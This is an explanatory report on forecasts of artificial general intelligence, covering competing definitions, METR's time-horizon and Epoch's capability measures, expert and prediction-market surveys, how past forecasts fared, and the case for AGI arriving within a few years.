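# The path to artificial general intelligence: when it might arrive, what remains to be solved, and whether today's AI tools speed it up or slow it down

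## What counts as AGI, and how progress towards it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. The phrase goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and security, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and a few colleagues came up with it independently. "General" distinguishes AGI from narrow systems such as chess programs, but it doesn't specify how good the system must be, compared with whom, at which tasks or at what price. Two forecasters who name the same year may therefore be predicting different events. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that some forecasters also change their definition from one forecast to the next.

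### From language model to agent

Most of the argument about AGI concerns large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers feed it a huge amount of text cut into short pieces (tokens). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have had a higher one. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token, given the text so far). The network learns things like grammar and chemistry, which nobody programs in, to the extent that they help with prediction.

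After pretraining, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. Sometimes the reward is based on the judgement of people who compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. For coding and mathematics, a program can judge the answers. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks each attempt (for example, by running tests on the code), and the training procedure makes the steps that led to successful attempts more probable.

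METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that any benchmark (a standard test for AI models) with automatic grading could also be used to train models. A test-maker who wants to avoid overstating the models' abilities therefore has to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies build for themselves.

Developers make an agent by wrapping a model in a program, called a scaffold, that gives it tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the job is finished or the agent reaches its limit on tokens or time. Running a finished model this way is called inference, as opposed to training, and the weights usually stay fixed throughout. What the agent learns about a project is kept in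 its running text or in notes it saves, and the next session starts from the same weights as the last.

### The definitions behind the forecasts

Legg uses a scale, which The Decoder describes in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond it. Frontier Voices describes the lower threshold more practically, as the point where a system no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. In an earlier post, Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*,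 called this a subtle redefinition that lowered the bar he and Legg had publicly discussed a year before.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, uses a much stricter definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, with performance in 2025 as the baseline. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panel forecasts agreement among more than half of its members that such a system exists, rather than the system's existence itself.

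Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, has two questions, each with a list of tests that a single unified system must pass. The easier one now goes by the name "weakly general AI". In its early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the system must:

- pass a Turing test (judges converse with it and try to tell it from a human) of the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize;
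- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question is about a "general AI system". In the version on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, average 90% accuracy on a broad set of academic questions, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, given suitable robot hardware. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, considers these criteria both too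 strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind, so a system that already does office work could fail to qualify because of the model car, while nothing on the list requires long projects or new scientific insight.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked thousands of published AI researchers when two milestones would be reached. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines outperform people in every possible task (80,000 Hours paraphrases this as doing the tasks better or more cheaply). "Full automation of labour" means that machines could take over every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, as reported in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be similar, and the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the milestones.

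The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of a company's AI research without people. In a present-day AI company, a SAR would have to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing as well as a research staff whose members were all as good as the company's best researcher. It could use at most 1% of the company's computing power to do so. It must also be able to replace all the company's coders using at most 5% of that power.

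The AI Futures Project defines a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as one that equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, such an AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Where the group still writes "AGI" on its charts, as in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it means TED-AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz omits these conditions in his summary of the group's November 2026 forecasts, describing TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work.

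A hypothetical product shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose a company sells a system called Clerk that does nine tenths of the tasks in every desk job better than the 90th-percentile professional, at twice the price of the human labour. People still do the remaining tenth, and Clerk cannot control a robot.

| Definition | Whom or what the system must match | Physical work? | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
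| Minimal AGI | Most people, on the thinking they typically do | No | Passes, unless the missing tenth includes things any adult can do |
| AGI in the expert panel's survey | 90th-percentile professionals | No | Passes |
| Weakly general AI | Set scores on four tests | No | Depends on the video game |
| General AI system | Set scores on four tests | Yes, the model car | Fails |
| High-level machine intelligence | People, in every possible task | Yes | Fails |
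| Full automation of labour | The whole workforce | Yes | Fails |
| SAR | A staff of the best AI researchers | No | Fails, unless its research taste is also the best |
| TED-AI | Top experts | No | Fails: it leaves a person in every job |

If the company raises the price to six times the cost of human labour, Clerk no longer meets the expert panel's definition of AGI, even though its abilities have not changed.

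### How METR builds a time horizon

Whichever definition of AGI they use, forecasters also want to know how fast the field is moving. Many rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR begins with about 230 tasks, grouped into some 80 families of similar exercises. They take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result of every task. METR then hires professionals in those fields, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. When there is no usable timing, METR uses an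 expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.

Next, an agent attempts every task several times, typically eight according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. The results go into a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

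METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most likely. (Tasks from a large family count for less, so that twenty near-copies do not dominate.) When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls away as tasks lengthen. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which gives

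80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with an h of 8 hours thus has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if its slope is 1, or 30 minutes if its slope is 0.5. The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. METR gives a strange example in which a better record on short tasks would lower the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve could fall more steeply, so its 50% horizon would drop from 12 hours to 9 while its 80% horizon would nearly double.

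Last, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. *Time horizon limitations*, written by a METR researcher, describes this trend, one doubling every six or seven months over the long run, as much more trustworthy than any single point. The estimate for a single model can be very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by refitting the curve many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

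The human timings are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Because the suite has few very long tasks, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

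A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The human timings come from people new to the task, who are closer to a freelancer on the first day than to someone who knows the project, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do half of an employee's two-hour jobs. Success also varies among tasks of similar length in the suite. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some work needs 98% reliability or more before anyone would delegate it. METR cannot measure that, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied, almost error-free tasks at each length.

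### What the Epoch Capabilities Index combines

Scores on a single benchmark start near zero and rise until they cluster near the maximum, where the benchmark no longer distinguishes a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

The method resembles how examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has an unknown ability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and a slope. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if enough other models link their benchmarks.

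The ECI scale has no natural zero and no maximum, so its points are not percentages. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. A model at 150 is therefore not one and a half times as capable as a model at 100, and 100 is not full marks. Gaps between models are still meaningful, because on a given benchmark a ten-point lead multiplies the predicted odds of a correct answer by the same factor anywhere on the scale. But ten points may not matter equally in practice at the top of the scale and lower down.

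In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project assumed for its model that the frontier was at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, and that each tenfold increase in training computation adds a fixed number of points. Anthropic keeps a version of the index for its own models, and the update uses it alongside Epoch's.

Neither scale has a point that corresponds to AGI. The AI Futures Project says it does not know what time horizon would correspond even to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must bend upwards if such a system is to arrive. How sharply it bends is largely guesswork, and according to METR, changing that assumption alone can move the AI Futures date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

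### An engineering problem or a research problem

People who call AGI an engineering problem claim that the known methods are enough: pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolds, with more computing power, better data, more training exercises and many repairs, though the work might still be vast and expensive. Others call it a research problem because they believe at least one necessary idea is missing and that extending the known methods will not supply it. The AI Futures Project lists the usual candidates as common sense, truly original thinking and continual learning, which means retaining what is learned from experience after training, as an employee does on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, is unimpressed by most such lists, but he finds continual learning and data efficiency (the ability to learn from few examples) plausible as limits.

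The lack of continual learning in AI agents can support both positions. An employee who has spent six months at a firm knows its code and which colleague to ask, while an agent with fixed weights starts each session from its notes. On the engineering view, longer notes, better search through them and frequent retraining will close this gap. On the research view, these measures are a substitute for learning, and nobody yet has a dependable method for continual learning itself.

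Extending a trend line is a reasonable way to estimate when AGI will arrive if the remaining work is engineering. If an idea is missing, the line could flatten at any time, and past scores can't be used to predict when someone will find that idea. But the past trend already reflects new ideas as well as engineering. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was new to language models during the years that METR's chart covers, and the line kept rising partly because researchers kept finding such ingredients. Engineering might also lead to the missing idea, since a company that built a Superhuman AI Researcher by engineering alone could set it to look for one.

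## When forecasters expect AGI, and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts stated or published in 2026 put AGI, under various definitions, anywhere from 2027 to the end of the century. The AI Futures Project is at the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely to arrive during 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is now making progress.

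Shane Legg has kept to roughly the same date for much longer. He already expected AGI around 2028 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, The Decoder reported. He was still "comfortable" with the 50% in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and he thought it premature to say that AGI had already arrived. By late November he had raised the figure to 65%, Inc. Russia reported, after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of which nobody had independently checked. Inc. Russia omits the word "minimal", but he presumably means the same threshold, since he was revising the same 50%. "By 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year, which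 matters when the date is this close.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His definition is much harder to meet than Legg's. At Davos in January, he said AGI would need *all* human cognitive capabilities, including those needed to come up with general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. In those remarks, which Marcus reproduces in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he estimated that such a system was five to ten years away. If he was using the same definition in October, he had cut his estimate by more than half in nine months.

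The other current dates are group medians. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page dates from mid-March 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Forecaster | Stated | What the forecast is about | Date or probability | Condition |
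|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Legg, in Inc. Russia | Nov 2026 | AGI, presumably "minimal" | 65% by 2028 | – |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | Oct 2026 | AGI (in January: every human cognitive capability) | 2028 or 2029 | – |
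| Metaculus users, in Longterm Wiki | Mar 2026 | General AI system, model car included | Median Sept 2032 | – |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI outdoes 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
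| AI researchers, in Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | Median 2098 | Science continues undisrupted |

The Institute's medians look earlier than they are, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That person would reach even odds only some time between 2050 and 2065, since 2065 is when the conditional probability gets to 75%. (Medians across a group don't combine exactly like this, but the direction is right.)

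### Where the dates come from

For its survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a given probability of being reached, and others gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she keeps the invitation vague and pays respondents so that people with strong views on AI risk don't dominate the sample. She also says "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

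The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. This may push the forecast dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs.

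The wording of the question matters far more. Researchers who were asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 2042, while those asked about every *occupation* gave 2098. That 56-year gap is narrower than in the 2023 round but still wide. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views on average, and the difference has to come from the questions. AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. 80,000 Hours offers two guesses. Respondents may picture people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines could do them better, or they may not have thought carefully. The two dates are consistent if the first guess is right, but if the second is right, neither deserves much trust, and citing 2042 alone hides the inconsistency.

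The news site Cybernews got similarly puzzling answers in October 2026 from a smaller survey, of 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents said AGI would take a breakthrough and also thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. Some researchers evidently believe an essential idea is missing but will be found soon.

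On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a spread of probabilities over dates and change it later. The main reason to listen to regular users is their track record on questions that resolve within months. But they get no feedback for years on a question about the 2030s, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer it are unusually keen on AI. The forecast is also very uncertain. On 30 October 2025 the median date for AGI on Metaculus was June 2033, with the middle half of the distribution running from October 2028 to June 2045.

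The Forecasting Research Institute asks both near-term and long-term questions of a single panel made up of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions. The results also show that "experts" do not share a single view. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

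To build a trend model, a forecaster chooses a curve to extend a measured series and a threshold to represent the milestone, then reads off the date when the curve crosses the threshold. Lifland and colleagues ran several such models in November and got dates for the SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the models depend on recent estimates of Anthropic's progress and would all be wrong if those estimates are too high. Forecasters also have to decide how much past data to fit, and they can mistake a burst of fast progress for the start of a new trend.

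Company leaders rarely publish the method behind their forecasts. They have the advantage of seeing systems that nobody outside has used, but they also raise money on the promise of AGI. Someone who thought AGI was 50 years off would also be less likely to found such a company. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That may be a good reason for urgency, but it makes it harder to treat his dates as plain estimates.

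### How opinion swung in 2025 and 2026

Researchers' forecasts barely moved in the first few years of the surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers first contacted in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2016 result. Among those who answered in both years, the combined forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Forecasts changed much more after ChatGPT launched. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for AI that can do every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

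Forecasts then began to shift faster. In late 2024 and early 2025 OpenAI presented o1 and o3, its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company knew how to build AGI. Hassabis put AGI three to five years away, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei put it two to three years away. The median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system moved from January 2032 on 22 December 2024 to April 2030 two months later.

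By the second half of 2025, forecasters were pushing their dates for AGI back again. 80,000 Hours gives several technical reasons. Training on mathematics and code had not made models much better at messier jobs such as booking a flight. More than two thirds of the improvement in models seemed to have come from letting them think for longer, and there weren't enough chips to repeat that increase. The AI Futures Project's first forecasting model had not accounted for further improvements becoming harder to find, and including this moved its dates one to two years later. The Metaculus median moved later too, to November 2033.

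This pessimism ended just after Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had finished explaining it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point, because programmers found they could leave it to work alone on sizeable projects. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents slop in October 2025, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. Instead, more data and computing power had made the models less likely to make a mistake at any single step, and eventually they could complete long jobs. He also came to think that longer thinking time had mattered less than the pessimists of 2025 believed.

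Measured progress was much steadier than opinion. Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster from September 2024, with no break in the trend during the gloomy months. GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was on trend. Hassabis's forecasts also ended close to where they began. In early 2025 he said three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, and by October 2026 he was back to 2028 or 2029.

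### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who sits on the Institute's panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He first checked his own March 2025 article, then his formal predictions for the panel from August 2025 and the other groups' forecasts on the same questions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

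| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
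| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often aimed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misjudged how scores grow. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points each interval will predict scores that are far too low.

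Todd's exercise has limits. The panel gave dated numerical forecasts, but he judged company leaders on looser public statements. Most of the misses also reflect one mistake, doubting that the post-2024 trend would continue, so five early milestones are weaker evidence than five independent surprises would be. Forecasters in a separate exercise for 2025 did better on benchmarks. Their combined forecast was about right on those, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

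The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about the experts it surveyed. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd's figure for the end of the year is higher still. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Institute's post that GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of 15 problems, and that the leading models had already solved three between them.

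Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an older test, from before ChatGPT. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to resolve. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The forecasters weren't simply cautious about technology in general, because they were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did. Across all the questions, neither individuals nor the group's median beat a formula that extended the current trend.

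Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. The Institute's median expert put it at 60% by 2040, counting substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but mathematicians have yet to validate the solution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of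 Technology finished a series of independent technical checks a week later, and that the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not yet recognised it.

*AI 2027*, which many readers in 2025 thought absurdly fast, has held up better than most forecasts. Todd reports that its authors estimated in 2026 that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places 24 months after its start would take 27 to 34 months. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38bn a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65bn. The estimate of the overall pace was a self-assessment, not an independent review. The scenario also described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, while their central estimate for the arrival of a superhuman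 coder was about a year and a half later.

Their trend model did worse. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues now think METR's report implies a factor of 1.7, which would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, forecasters with some of the shortest timelines in the field also expected this acceleration too late.

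### Whether early benchmarks mean early AGI

The 2022 tournament and the 2025 panel covered different years and tests, but forecasters in both expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. That is a fair reason to move a distant AGI forecast closer, but it doesn't prove that the forecast is too late or show how far to move it.

Todd expected FrontierMath to be nearly solved in 2030, and models got there more than three years early. If the expert panel's median of 2050 is off by the same three or four years, AGI arrives in 2046 or 2047. Correcting by proportion gives a much earlier date. Todd expected a wait of four or five years, and it took 13 months, about a quarter of the time. Shrinking the 24 years between the panel's survey and 2050 by the same factor puts AGI in the early 2030s. The track record doesn't show which correction to use. The proportional one makes sense if AGI is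 a continuation of the progress that benchmarks measure. If AGI depends on something they don't measure, even subtracting three or four years may be too much.

Forecasters were also right that some changes would be slow. Like most of the others, Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. If a definition of AGI requires machines to take over actual jobs, progress toward it also has to be judged by these slower economic effects.

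The people who were best at near-term questions in the 2022 tournament didn't share a view of the long run either. The Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This evidence is indirect because it concerns estimates of catastrophe, not dates for AGI, but it gives little support for adopting the long-range views of whoever predicted the benchmarks correctly. AI forecasters don't yet solve this problem. They now match the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but researchers don't yet know how far that skill extends to less ordinary ones.

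The experts have changed their views only modestly in response to their misses. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had its panel rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average from 7.50 to 7.89. A more direct check is due in 2030, when the 2022 tournament's question on AGI resolves. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

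## The case that AGI is a few years away

Most people who expect AGI within a few years think companies can keep improving models with existing methods, and they point out that none of the barriers sceptics have named has held for long. They don't claim to know exactly how to build AGI, but they expect AI systems to soon do AI research themselves and find any essential idea that is still missing. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project make this argument. So do METR's Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human preferences. Dario Amodei's early 2025 forecast of two to three years points to the same period.

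Measured progress has, if anything, sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), it found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. The acceleration seems to have come with reasoning models. Christiano accepts that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but he told an audience in Toronto that there was "really no evidence that that slowdown will occur in the next four years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

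The obstacles of 2025, for example, did not stop progress. Wiblin noted that agents became useful on large projects although nobody had solved continual learning. A sceptic can reply that the unsolved problem may still matter for longer or less familiar work, and that models trained on exercises in a data centre will do badly outside it. But Christiano thinks, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it.

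People who claim that AI will supply the missing ideas most often cite mathematics as a precedent. Christiano said that AI had produced a surge of advances in October 2026 that surpassed the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning saw a similar surge. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He changed his mind after watching progress in fields where a computer can check the answers and considering what it implies for AI research.

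The analogy with mathematics is suggestive but imperfect. A program can check a formal proof with little computation, while a new training method that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and large experiments tie up expensive chips. Christiano himself calls machine learning "messier" and more limited by computing power, but he adds that it gets far more attention and investment, since automating AI research is a major goal of the companies that build the models. Many of the autumn's mathematical results also still await independent checking, so the precedent may turn out to be weaker than it now appears.

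### Extending the time horizon

The simplest calculation in favour of early dates uses METR's time horizons. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months needed = log₂(target horizon / present horizon) × months per doubling

A horizon of one working month would be 167 hours (a 2,000-hour working year divided by 12). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so reaching a month would take about 3.8 more doublings. METR's long-run trend is roughly one doubling every seven months, but its data for models released since 2024 suggest a doubling time closer to four months.

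| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, spring 2026 (counted from April) | 5.8 | 23 months (March 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |

The technology is the same in every row. Requiring the model to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, adds 10 months to the wait at the faster rate and 15 months at the slower one. Many headline dates don't specify a success rate, even though the choice can shift them by that much.

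If the 50% horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, it reaches a working month in September 2027 instead of May. The slowdown adds only four months because 2.5 of the 3.8 doublings are complete by the end of December, and the remaining 1.3 take nine months. An error in the starting point matters about as much. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 6 hours, the calculation needs one more doubling, which adds four to seven months.

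All of these dates fall before 2030, which helps explain why the argument persuades people. But METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so its current tasks can't show whether the trend continues from there to 167 hours. A model with a month-long horizon would complete half of the month-long tasks in a suite drawn mostly from software work, which is not the same as AGI. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks.

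### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project originally built its forecasting model around these horizons. The model estimates how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) AI needs to reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates how automation speeds up further research.

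The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the work behind *AI 2027* had, in significant part because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo said his own forecast was "around 2030", and the model's new date for superintelligence was 2034.

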